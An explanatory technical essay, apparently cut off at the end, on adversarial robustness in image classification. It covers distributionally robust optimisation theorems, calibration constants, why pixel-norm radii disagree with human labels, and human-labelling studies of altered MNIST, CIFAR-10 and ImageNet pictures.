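The best parameter w is 0 for the first distribution and 1 for the second. The second distribution is also harder. No choice of w brings its loss below 0.5, perhaps because a bad camera took the pictures.

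DRO minimises the larger of the two losses. Below w = 0.75 the second loss is larger and falling, and above 0.75 the first is larger and rising. The minimum is therefore at w = 0.75, where both losses equal 0.5625. The slopes there are 1.5 and −0.5, which cancel if the first distribution has weight 1/4 and the second 3/4. Ordinary training on a dataset mixed in those proportions would also give w = 0.75.

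Theorem 1 generalises this to any finite set of distributions P₁, …, P_K. Let w\* be a local minimum of the DRO problem, meaning that no small change in the parameters lowers the highest expected loss, and let every expected loss be differentiable there. Then there are weights λ₁, …, λ_K, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,\nabla C_{P_k}(w^*)=0.$$

The left side is the gradient of the average loss on a mixture that draws from each P_k with probability λ_k, so a point where the left side is zero is a stationary point of that loss.

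The proof is by contradiction. Suppose no weighted average of the K gradients is zero, and let u be the average closest to zero. Every gradient then has a positive inner product with u, so a small step in the direction −u lowers all K losses. This lowers the highest loss, which contradicts the assumption that w\* is a local minimum. Some weighted average must therefore be zero. The argument does not require a convex loss, so it applies to neural networks. It also works with only the distributions that tie for the highest loss, since a small enough step cannot raise any other distribution's loss above theirs.

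### Calibration constants

At w = 0.75, the loss on the easier distribution is 0.5625 above its minimum, while the loss on the harder one is only 0.0625 above its own. DRO has sacrificed a lot on one distribution for a small gain on the other, because it counts the unavoidable 0.5 as if training could reduce it. With calibration constants r_P, the problem becomes

$$\min_w\;\max_{P\in Q}\;\big(C_P(w)-r_P\big).$$

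Subtracting 0.5 from the second loss leaves w² and (w − 1)², which balance at w = 0.5 with equal weights. The table shows how the solution changes with the unavoidable loss and the constant.

| Unavoidable loss on the harder distribution | Constant subtracted | w | Weight on the harder distribution | Avoidable loss, easier distribution | Avoidable loss, harder distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
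| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 3/4 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once the unavoidable loss reaches 1, all the weight goes to the harder distribution, and the resulting model is the same as one trained on that distribution alone. Too large a constant has the opposite effect, as the last row shows.

Theorem 3 is a converse to Theorem 1. It states that any local minimum w\* of the average loss on a mixture of distributions from Q is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem with r_P = C_P(w\*). Every calibrated loss is then zero at w\*. If the highest of them were negative at a nearby point, every loss would be lower there than at w\*, and so would their average, which is impossible because w\* is a local minimum of that average. In the example, equal weights give w = 0.5 and losses of 0.25 and 0.75. These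 constants have the same effect as 0 and 0.5, because only the difference between them matters.

The converse is easy to prove because the proof sets the constants after training, to whatever losses the model ended up with. We therefore learn little from calling a model a DRO solution until someone has fixed the constants.

Słowik and Bottou suggest setting r_P to the lowest loss the model can reach when trained on P alone. The calibrated problem then looks for one model that does almost as well on each distribution as a model trained only on that distribution. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) analysed the same choice in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. In one example, a single number must estimate the means of two distributions under squared loss. One distribution always gives 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The estimate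 must be either 0.3 or 0.6. Plain DRO picks 0.6 because its highest loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Yet 0.3 is the better compromise between the true means, 0.1 and 0.5. Its loss is at most 0.03 above the best available for each distribution, while the gap for 0.6 reaches 0.21.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where the calibrated method does worse. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second looks clearly preferable, and plain DRO picks it. But a third model has losses of 0 and 1, so the best achievable losses on the two distributions are 0 and 0.4. After subtracting these, the calibrated method picks the first model by a very small margin. The best achievable losses are therefore not always the right constants to subtract, even when they are known exactly.

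### Infinitely many distributions

A perturbation set usually generates an infinite ambiguity set, and the proof of Theorem 1 then fails at two steps. First, the averages of infinitely many gradients can come arbitrarily close to zero without any average being zero. Second, the resulting sequence of mixtures, whose gradients shrink towards zero, may not converge to any distribution.

Słowik and Bottou illustrate the second problem with the family of all normal distributions on the real line with variance 1. For each t, they mix t² of these distributions in equal parts, with centres spread evenly between −t and t. As t grows, the mixture flattens, and the probability of any fixed interval shrinks to zero. The limit would have to be a uniform distribution over the whole line, which does not exist.

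Tightness rules this out. A family of distributions is tight if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set (for lists of numbers, a closed and bounded set) has probability at least 1 − ε under every member of the family. The family of all normal distributions is not tight, because any bounded interval misses almost all the probability of a normal distribution centred far enough away. Any family of distributions over 32-by-32 colour images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is tight, because all such images lie in a 3,072-dimensional cube, which is compact and has probability 1 under every member.

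Theorem 2 covers tight families, with or without calibration constants. It also requires the gradient of each expected loss to be the average of some function h(z, w) that is bounded and continuous, and that changes by at most M times the change in w. Under these conditions, if w\* is a local DRO minimum, the closed convex hull of Q contains a distribution P_mix with

$$\nabla C_{P_{\mathrm{mix}}}(w^*)=0.$$

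The closed convex hull consists of all mixtures of distributions in Q, together with the limits of sequences of such mixtures. Because there is a bound on how fast h changes, a single step would lower all the losses by at least some fixed amount if the averages of the gradients stayed away from zero. There must therefore be a sequence of mixtures whose gradients shrink to zero. Kuhn and colleagues call Prokhorov's theorem the key tool for showing that ambiguity sets are compact. Here, together with tightness, it guarantees that some sequence of these mixtures converges to a distribution. Because h is bounded and continuous, the gradient at the limit is zero.

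Networks with rectified linear units do not strictly meet the continuity condition, because their gradients can jump where a unit switches on. The theorem is therefore at best a guide for these networks.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets the adversary move each picture at random within a ball of radius ε, keeping its label, and proves that the resulting set of distributions is convex and compact. This set includes every P_φ, so it also includes all their mixtures and limits. P_mix therefore consists entirely of permitted pictures with labels copied from the originals. If the ball around a handwritten 3 contains a 5, P_mix may contain that 5 with the label "3".

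### Why the theorem does not supply a robust dataset

Theorem 2 seems to promise a collection of pictures on which ordinary training would produce a robust model. Słowik and Bottou raise this possibility themselves, but the theorem only shows that w\* is a stationary point of the average loss on P_mix. A stationary point can also be a maximum. Their example uses the losses

$$C_1(w)=\tanh(1+w)+\epsilon w^2,\qquad C_2(w)=\tanh(1-w)+\epsilon w^2,$$

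where ε is small. The larger of the two is lowest at w = 0, where both are about 0.76. Equal weights make the slopes cancel there, as Theorem 1 requires, but w = 0 is a local maximum of the average. With ε = 0.01, gradient descent on the average that starts just to the right of zero ends near w = 2.76. The average loss has by then fallen to about 0.10, but the higher of the two losses has risen to about 1.08. Training on the mixture has made the worst case worse.

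Słowik and Bottou expect such cases to be rare in large networks, because the loss along these networks' training paths is nearly flat except in a few directions, where it curves upwards. They called this "a safe bet" in 2021, but conceded in the published version, *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (2022), that a definitive statement needs more evidence and a formal framework.

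Large networks also raise a different difficulty. If a network had zero loss on every distribution in Q, every gradient would be zero, and any mixture would satisfy the theorem. Even the unaltered photographs would qualify as P_mix, although ordinary training on them produces vulnerable networks. The 2022 version discusses a related problem with subpopulations. When a network fits all its training examples almost perfectly, reweighting them makes little difference, and regularisation (any pressure towards some solutions over others) determines which of the many possible fits training finds. Słowik and Bottou reply that one can treat regularisation as data augmentation, which replaces each example with a set of nearby examples. The losses are then no longer all zero, so the weights matter again.

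A model can be the best available on the worst distribution and still not be robust. Meunier and colleagues place three points on a line. The point at 0 has label −1 and probability 1/2, and the points at −1 and 1 have label +1 and probability 1/4 each. The adversary can move each point by up to 1. Suppose only two classifiers are available. One answers +1 to the left of −1/2, the other answers +1 to the right of 1/2, and both answer −1 everywhere else. An adversary who must move before seeing the classifier does best to move both outer points to 0 and the middle point left or right at random. Each classifier is wrong 3/4 of the time on that distribution, so both are the best available there, but an adversary who knows which one it faces can make every answer wrong. Choosing between the two at random reduces the error under attack to 3/4. Meunier and colleagues proved that, in general, allowing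 random choice closes this kind of gap between the error when the adversary moves first and the error when it moves second.

Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, obtained a stronger result than Theorem 1 for a finite set of distributions. They call the earlier result existential because it does not identify the mixture. They let the model be any bounded function and choose the mixture on which the lowest achievable loss is highest. For squared loss and cross-entropy, under mild conditions, a function that fits this mixture optimally also solves the DRO problem. A suitable dataset therefore exists when the distributions are few and the model is flexible enough to fit them optimally. Their work deals with groups of data, not altered images.

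The result does not carry over easily to infinite perturbation sets. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that a best classifier and a worst distribution both exist when the adversary can move each input within a closed ball. But fitting a flexible function to the worst distribution determines its values only at the pictures in that distribution, so an adversary can look for errors elsewhere in the ball.

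Attempts to build a robust dataset in practice have mostly been disappointing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes a dataset modified to keep only the image features that an adversarially trained network relied on. A new network trained on it in the ordinary way appeared fairly robust. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, rebuilt such a dataset for CIFAR-10 and trained four kinds of network on it. One was 52.9% accurate under projected gradient attacks with a radius of 8/255 but 0% accurate under AutoAttack, and none of the other three exceeded 0.4% under AutoAttack. With adversarial training, the same four kinds of network scored between 19% and 35% under AutoAttack.

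Tsilivis and colleagues also tried optimising the training images and labels directly, so that a simple model fitted to them would withstand attacks. The result was much the same, with one network's accuracy falling from 67% under projected gradient attacks to 0% under AutoAttack. The networks' gradients had almost vanished around correctly classified images, which made attacks that follow the gradient ineffective, but AutoAttack includes attacks that don't need it. Neither dataset is the P_mix of Theorem 2, so these failures don't contradict the theorem, but they show that data derived from a robust network need not make another network robust. More recently, *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) reports that ordinary training on a small synthetic dataset, built to imitate the course of adversarial training, improves robustness compared with earlier synthetic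 datasets, though this is a weaker result than matching adversarial training itself.

### From subpopulations to perturbations

Słowik and Bottou developed their theory mainly for subpopulations, such as different ethnic groups in face recognition, and give a practical procedure for them. An engineer lists the groups at risk and trains the model on each group separately to find the best performance it can reach. If that performance is unacceptable for some group, DRO cannot help, because no shared model can do better on a group than the best model for that group alone. The engineer then needs better data or a better model. If the results are acceptable, they become the calibration constants for DRO. After a trial deployment, the engineer examines the worst errors for signs of a group missing from the list.

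For adversarial examples, the perturbation set replaces the list of groups, and the dilemma between a narrow and a broad set also applies to P_mix. If the set is narrow, P_mix lacks the larger changes that are still invisible. If it is broad, P_mix can include dithering patterns that disturb people too. These patterns correspond to the harder distribution in the two-loss example, and without a suitable constant they can receive most or all of the weight.

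Training on each distribution separately is infeasible even for a finite perturbation set. If each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 had only two permitted versions, there would be 2^50,000 functions φ, a number with more than 15,000 digits. The computation required by Agarwal and Zhang's method grows in proportion to the number of distributions. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports progress towards handling more groups, but this still requires a list of manageable length.

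The sheer number of perturbations may not be the deepest obstacle, though. An engineer could attach an allowance ρ(x′, y) to each altered picture x′ with recorded label y, and let the constant for a distribution be the average allowance of its pictures. The worst case then splits up picture by picture, just as it does without constants:

$$\max_{\varphi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell((\varphi(x),y),w)-\rho(\varphi(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\big(\ell((x',y),w)-\rho(x',y)\big)\Big].$$

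No one would have to go through the functions φ one by one. For the 3 altered into a 5, an allowance equal to its loss of about 3.9 would remove the adversary's reason to choose the 5, and an infinite allowance would amount to removing it from the perturbation set. But to set the allowance, someone has to know that people now see the picture as a 5, and that judgement is again the missing information.

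Isolated training measures how hard a distribution is to learn, and people may disagree with labels that are easy to learn, so it would not supply that judgement even for a single perturbation. Suppose one permitted φ turns every 3 into a 5 and every 5 into a 3, while the labels stay the same. A network trained only on this distribution would learn to label 5s as 3s and 3s as 5s, and would probably reach about the same loss as on clean digits. The calibration constant would then make no allowance for the change of meaning.

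### How much an imperfect set matters

The theorems hold for any tight ambiguity set that meets the smoothness conditions, including one that matches human perception perfectly. They show that the outcome depends on the set, but not that every imperfect set is useless. Proving that would require a measure of how much damage a given error in the set does, which the theorems don't provide.

An error in the ambiguity set does little harm if the distributions it adds or omits have almost the same optimal model as the rest, as a variation on the two-loss example shows. Suppose the set should contain only a distribution with the loss w², for which w = 0 is optimal, but it also contains one with the loss (w − 1)². DRO then gives w = 0.5, and the loss on the correct distribution rises from 0 to 0.25. If the unwanted distribution has the loss (w − 0.1)² instead, DRO gives w = 0.05 and the loss rises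 to only 0.0025. Similarly, if the set should contain both distributions but omits the second, DRO gives w = 0, and the loss on the omitted distribution is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

In 2021 Słowik and Bottou supported their warning by citing Sharif and colleagues on the failings of pixel norms, since the theorems contain no evidence about human vision. The 2022 version keeps the theorems and the warning but has a milder conclusion. Słowik and Bottou grant there that DRO "has been shown to help" against adversarial examples, and say only that it may not be a complete solution without a precise understanding of which images people cannot tell apart. The theorems support this claim better than the stronger one. Whether a pixel distance adds or omits changes that matter depends on the images and on how people label them.

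## Why no single radius works when the distance disagrees with human labels

After choosing a distance, one can adjust only the radius of the usual perturbation set. Tramèr and colleagues showed that if the distance ranks pictures differently from human labels, adjusting the radius only trades one fault for another. They also proved that a distance without this problem would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

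### Aligned distances and the smallest change of label

Let O(x) be the labelling oracle's answer for picture x (a human label or "garbage"). A distance is aligned with these labels if every picture with the same label as x is nearer to x than every picture with a different one. In symbols, for all x, x₁ and x₂,

$$O(x_1)=O(x)\neq O(x_2)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2).$$

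A distance is misaligned if it disagrees with human labels in even one case, and pixel norms disagree in many. For example, under L0 a handwritten 3 is almost certainly nearer to a 5 than to a copy of itself shifted sideways.

Tramèr and colleagues write ε\*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{O(x),\text{garbage}\}\}.$$

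For that 3, which became a 5 when 20 pixels changed, ε\* under L0 is at most 20.

### The trade-off

Suppose that ε\* for the 3 is exactly 20 pixels, and that the sideways shift changes 100.

| Radius, in changed pixels | The 5, at distance 20 | The shifted 3, at distance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Outside | Outside, so training does not cover it |
| 20 to 99 | Inside, with the label "3" | Outside, so training does not cover it |
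| 100 or more | Inside, with the label "3" | Inside |

The general argument has the same form. Let x₂ be the nearest picture to x with another label, at distance ε\*(x). If the distance is misaligned at x, some harmless version x₁ is at least as far away as x₂. Any ball that contains x₁ then contains x₂ as well. (The paper counts a radius of exactly ε\* as safe, but a ball that includes its own boundary already contains x₂, so the radius has to be strictly smaller.)

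At a radius of ε\* or more, an invariance error is certain for any model that meets the training objective at x, because a model that gives x's label to the whole ball also gives it to x₂. At a smaller radius, an error on x₁ is possible but not certain, because the model may classify x₁ correctly even though training does not force it to. Tramèr and colleagues write that the model "might misclassify" x₁, and they call the objective insufficient. A network trained with too large a radius can still classify x₂ correctly if it does not fully meet the objective at x.

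The argument also requires x₂ to have a label. The definition of alignment treats unreadable pictures as differently labelled, whereas the definition of ε\* excludes them. A distance could therefore be misaligned solely because some unreadable scribbles are closer to x than some harmless changes are. A large radius would then force the model to label scribbles, which is a less serious error than labelling a 5 as a 3.

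In practice, one radius has to apply to a whole dataset. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, advises making it as large as possible while preserving classes. The radius must then stay below the smallest ε\* of any picture, so one picture with a small ε\* limits the protection of all the others. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, propose regions that vary in size instead. With two classes, the region around x contains every point nearer to x than to any real example of the other class. If the positive examples are at 0 and 9 on a line and the only negative example is at 10, the region around 0 extends to 5 and the region around 9 extends only to 9.5.

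This removes the problem of the fragile picture, but the trade-off arises even for a single picture with its own radius. Their ideal classifier gives each altered picture the label of the nearest real picture under the chosen distance. It would call the altered 5 a 3 unless a real 5 were nearer.

### Different digits closer than noisy copies

Goodfellow found the closest pair of differently labelled MNIST digits under each of four norms, including L1, which is the sum of the absolute changes. He left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He then measured the distance between a 4 and a copy of it with random noise of up to 0.3 added to each pixel.

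| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7 (closest under L0) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 7 and a 9 (closest under L1) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| A 4 and a 9 (closest under L2) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Another 4 and 9 (closest under L∞) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and its noisy copy | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Under L2, three of the four mismatched pairs are closer together than the 4 and its noisy copy. A Euclidean radius of 4.8, just large enough to allow the noise, would therefore also allow an adversary to turn one of these 4s into a 9. L0 and L1 give the wrong order for all four pairs. Only L∞ gives the right order, which Goodfellow attributes to the cap on every pixel, because it stops the adversary from concentrating the change on a few pixels to draw or erase ink. He mainly meant to discourage the use of L2, and he notes that L0 and L1 can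 do better in other examples.

The margin under L∞ is smaller than it looks. Averaging the closest 4 and 9 pixel by pixel gives a picture that is at most 0.38 from each. People cannot label it both "4" and "9", so at a radius of 0.38, at least one of the balls around the two digits contains a picture that does not share its digit's label. Distances between pictures in a dataset are only a rough guide to ε\*, and Tramèr and colleagues found that labels can change within 0.3 of real digits.

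CIFAR-10 shows the same gap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, report that the closest training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart in L∞, nearly seven times the usual radius of 8/255. Yet Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that changes within that radius can alter the label people give a picture. When they attacked 10,000 test pictures, their network misclassified 2,629. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled these altered pictures. The researchers judged 727 invalid because hardly any labeller could recognise the original class. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

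For those pictures ε\* is probably no more than 8/255. The count is rough because so few people did the labelling, and it may miss many cases because the attack searched for changes that fool the network rather than people. Better networks may make such cases more common. In a simple mathematical model, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) finds that attacks on an ordinary classifier exploit features with little connection to the human label, while attacks on a robust classifier change the feature most closely tied to that label.

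Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues made a similar comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025). They applied 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog at various strengths, to 5,000 pictures. Many of these corruptions were as large in L∞ as the difference between two photographs of different classes. Any L∞ limit that excluded differences between classes therefore also excluded several corruptions that leave the subject recognisable. Not all 150 are harmless, though, and the researchers concede that the strongest weather effects tend to remove most of the information in a picture.

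### Repairs that need the human label

The trade-off also affects how researchers count errors. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions of an error, which compare the model's answer on the altered picture with its own earlier answer, with the true label of the original, or with the true label of the altered picture. Suppose a model correctly called the original digit a 3, and the digit is then altered into a 5. If the model still answers "3", it makes an error only under the third definition. If it answers "5", it makes an error under the first two but not the third. Standard adversarial training uses the true label of the original, which matches the true label of the altered picture only while the radius stays below ε\*.

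Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, keep the original label but restrict the adversary. It may make only changes of size ε or less that leave the answer of a reference labeller g unchanged:

$$\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad g(x+\delta)=g(x).$$

The radius can now be large. At 100 pixels the set contains the shifted 3, and the second condition removes the 5. Suggala and colleagues proved that if g is as accurate as any classifier can be, and the model can represent any function, then minimising the ordinary error plus this adversarial error gives an equally accurate classifier. Without the second condition, they could prove this only if practically no picture has a differently labelled neighbour within ε, so the radius must be below ε\* almost everywhere. But for images g is human vision, so a person would have to label every altered picture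 used in training.

Muthukumar and colleagues make the limit depend on the direction of a change as well as its size. For each direction u that eventually leads to another class, let g\*(x, u) be the distance to the point where the label changes. The threat of a change δ is then

$$\max_{u}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g^*(x,u)},$$

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves in the direction u. Every change that alters the label has a threat above 1, so a limit of 1 never demands a wrong answer. It can still exclude harmless changes that lie partly in a dangerous direction.

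Computing g\* exactly requires the true label of every possible picture, so Muthukumar and colleagues approximate it. They use the directions from x to 50 representative training pictures of every other class, and assume that the label changes halfway along each one. On ImageNet, this approximation separated most of the corruptions from the changes of class, as did DreamSim, a learned perceptual distance. But each change of class replaced one whole photograph with another, which is an easier case than a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change.

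### Why an aligned distance would solve the whole task

These repairs rely on human labels in some form. An aligned distance would have to contain the information in those labels too, because constructing one is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with people (Tramèr and colleagues, Lemma 4).

For the first half of the proof, suppose we have an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, which for digits means ten pictures. A new picture x with unknown label y shares its label with only one of the ten, so by the definition of alignment that example is the nearest to x. Choosing the nearest neighbour's label therefore classifies every digit correctly, without any training. Recognising unreadable pictures takes an eleventh example. For CIFAR-10, this method would need ten labelled photographs instead of 50,000.

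For the other half, suppose we have a perfect classifier f. We can define the distance between two pictures as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Pictures with the same label are then always nearer than pictures with different labels, so the distance is aligned.

### What the lemma leaves open

Alignment is much stricter than agreement with human judgements of similarity, because it requires any two dogs to be closer to each other than any dog is to any cat. A white cat on a sofa probably looks more like a small white dog on the same sofa than like a black cat at night, so a distance that reproduced human judgements perfectly would be misaligned. The lemma therefore doesn't rule out a reliable perceptual distance in Słowik and Bottou's sense.

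Such a distance would be enough if the perturbation set only had to contain changes people cannot see. The trade-off would return if the set also had to contain every visible change that keeps the label. For example, tilting a photograph is easy to notice but keeps its label, while a short pen stroke can turn one digit into another.

The lemma also concerns perfect agreement, and an approximate distance is much easier to build. If a classifier agrees with people on 99% of pictures, the distance built from it as in the proof is right for at least 98% of randomly chosen pairs. But an adversary does not choose pairs at random. If training allows only the altered pictures that this classifier labels the same as the original, it leaves out every harmless change that fools the classifier, and a defence most needs to cover those changes.

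A distance might also work near real pictures but not elsewhere. Yang and colleagues proved that if differently labelled pictures are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on all of them and keeps its answer under every change smaller than r. This classifier measures a picture's distance to the nearest real example of each class and picks the closest class. A change smaller than r leaves the picture less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays the same. This holds even if two dogs are further apart than a dog and a cat, so the distance does not have to be aligned.

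For CIFAR-10, the gap of 0.212 would allow an r of 0.106, or about 27/255. But the gap describes only the pictures in the dataset, while the theorem assumes that the original label remains correct throughout the ball. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, pictures at 8/255 misled people, which suggests that this assumption fails for some images.

Pictures close to real ones are also a tiny part of what a network can receive. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% probability. For a conventional CIFAR-10 network, the resulting pictures varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real pictures of one class. Even the most robust networks they tested confidently classified vast numbers of pictures that people would not. An adversary can use most of these pictures only if it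 may submit any picture, rather than just small changes to real ones.

### Overly robust features

A radius above ε\* forces a model to give wrong answers, but often this does not lower its test accuracy, because the test set contains few of the pictures on which the model is wrong. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large set of such digits might not include their altered ones. A model can then fit the training data at too large a radius, as long as the balls around differently labelled examples do not overlap.

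Doing well on new digits also requires a feature that predicts the label and the adversary cannot easily change. Tramèr and colleagues call such a feature overly robust if people do not use it. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. In general, this count is weak evidence of whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive and withstands L∞ changes of 0.4.

They formalised the idea with a classification task that has two equally likely classes, z = +1 and z = −1. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, and people label an input by the sign of x₁ alone. An adversary must change x₁ by at least 1/2 to alter the human label, so ε\* is 1/2 in L∞. The second feature, x₂, equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise. In the world at large k is big. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But whoever collects the dataset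 discards unusual inputs, which lowers k to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class 95.5% of the time. (There are also many weakly informative features, and a small share of recorded labels is wrong.)

The next table compares two simple classifiers on the collected data, assuming that 1% of the recorded labels are wrong.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at radius 0.4 | Accuracy at radius 0.99 |
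|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁, the feature people use | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Sign of x₂, the overly robust feature | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

At a radius of 0.4, the training objective favours x₁, the feature that people use. At 0.99 it favours x₂, because the adversary can reverse the sign of x₁ but can only move x₂ from 1 to 0.01. The classifier based on x₂ then scores 94.5% against the recorded labels. Its worst-case accuracy against the labels people would give the altered inputs is zero, because the adversary can always reverse the human label without changing the classifier's answer.

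Tramèr and colleagues also use this task to explain ordinary sensitivity errors, and that explanation is less convincing. They argue that the most accurate classifier also relies on the weak features, so tiny changes to many of them can fool it. But the recorded label depends only on x₁ and chance, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone is as accurate as any other and withstands all changes below 1/2. The result about x₂ does not depend on the argument about weak features.

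Randomising x₂ during training would break its link with the label and push the model back to relying on x₁. But someone must first know that people ignore x₂, which is again knowledge about human labelling.

High accuracy under attack is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the features people use. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with four robust ImageNet networks. They generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the networks confidently choose different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between those labels. Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures for which it was one of the two networks, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

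The figures near 50% overstate the networks' disagreement with people. On each picture the two targeted networks preferred different labels, so a person's choice always agreed with exactly one of them, and the average across the four networks had to be about 50%. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks that were not used to design the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

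## Human studies of whether small distances mean similar images

The trade-off over the radius matters in practice only if people give different labels to pictures that are close in a pixel norm. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 participants, having separate groups label the original pictures and the altered versions. They used labels rather than asking how similar two pictures looked because pictures can be alike in many ways. The two versions of a picture could not be perceptually similar if the groups disagreed about what it showed, and probably were similar if the groups agreed.

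### Three groups for each norm

Each norm had its own study, with three groups of people. The first group saw unaltered pictures. The second saw ordinary adversarial examples, designed to fool a network but not people. The third saw pictures at about the same distance from the originals, but designed to mislead people as well. Each person labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten labels for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The attacks targeted Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, which were among the hardest to fool at the time.

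For L0, the team used 75 MNIST digits. An automatic attack produced the ordinary adversarial examples, changing about 38 of 784 pixels (4.9%) on average. A team member drew the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 pixels. For L2 and L∞, the team used 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and generated both kinds automatically, at the same distance from the original. They steered the ordinary version towards a high SSIM (structural similarity) and the misleading one towards a low one. SSIM is an older formula for image quality that gives identical pictures a score of 1 and different pictures a lower score.

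The table shows how often people's labels matched the original.

| Norm | Distance | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (digits) | 35 to 38 pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 (CIFAR-10) | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ (CIFAR-10) | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits are the clearest case of a change in meaning. The majority vote was right for none of the misleading digits, yet people's average confidence was 4.19, not far below the 4.47 for unaltered digits, so they evidently saw a different digit. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, confidence fell from more than 4 to about 3, so many people probably could not make out the picture and were guessing. Tramèr and colleagues would not count such pictures as relabelled.

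The last two columns show results for two sets of images, both at an L2 distance of exactly 6. People labelled 89% of one set correctly and 57% of the other, so the distance alone doesn't determine whether people can still name the picture.

### Similar pictures at large distances

The slightly rotated dog and horse in Sharif and colleagues' paper show the opposite failure, in which similar images are far apart. They were more than two and a half times as far from their originals in L2 as the pictures that misled people, and more than eight times as far in L∞. A ball wide enough to contain the rotated dog would also contain those misleading pictures. Few people would dispute that the rotated dog still looks like a dog, though the team did not show the rotated pictures to participants and the figures come from only two pairs.

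SSIM seems to capture something that pixel norms miss, since raising or lowering it at a fixed pixel distance made a large difference to people's responses. But it can also be low for similar images and high for different ones. The rotated horse scored only 0.36 against its original, while two pictures of different animals scored 0.89 and a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face. Copies of the same animal picture and portrait with random noise added scored lower, at 0.77 and 0.87. The team chose these examples to make a point, so they don't show how often SSIM fails in these ways.

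Sharif and colleagues point out that combining several measures does not easily solve the problem either. A rule that requires a change to satisfy two measures at once still excludes every harmless change that either measure excludes, while a rule that requires it to satisfy only one still admits every harmful change that either measure admits.

### How much depends on the radius

The distances in these studies were large. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is 25.5/255, more than three times the common limit of 8/255. An L2 distance of 6 is about three and a half times the largest L2 distance possible within that limit for a picture of this size. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no accepted upper limit in the literature. They concede that smaller changes might not mislead people, but add that ordinary attacks might then fail too.

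The pictures were also only 28 or 32 pixels across, so changing a few pixels can greatly affect what they depict. The hand-drawn digits show that misleading pictures exist within the L0 ball, but not that an attack on a network would find them. The automatic attack changed slightly more pixels, yet people's accuracy was still 97%.

Bartoldson and colleagues provide some evidence on both points, since their pictures stayed within 8/255 and came from an automatic attack on a very robust network. Their three human labellers labelled both the attacked and the clean versions of the 2,629 pictures that had fooled the network. They were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked versions, and each was at least 21% less accurate. The clean versions provide a needed baseline, because pictures that fool a good network may be hard to label even without the attack. However, the labellers saw the clean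 versions second, so some of the difference may come from practice or memory.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label about 90% of the 10,000 attacked pictures correctly, assuming they would make no mistakes on the 7,371 that the network got right. The estimate implies an average human accuracy of about 64% on the other 2,629. So the original label probably remains right for most pictures at the usual radius, and becomes wrong or doubtful for a minority.

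### Whether people notice the change

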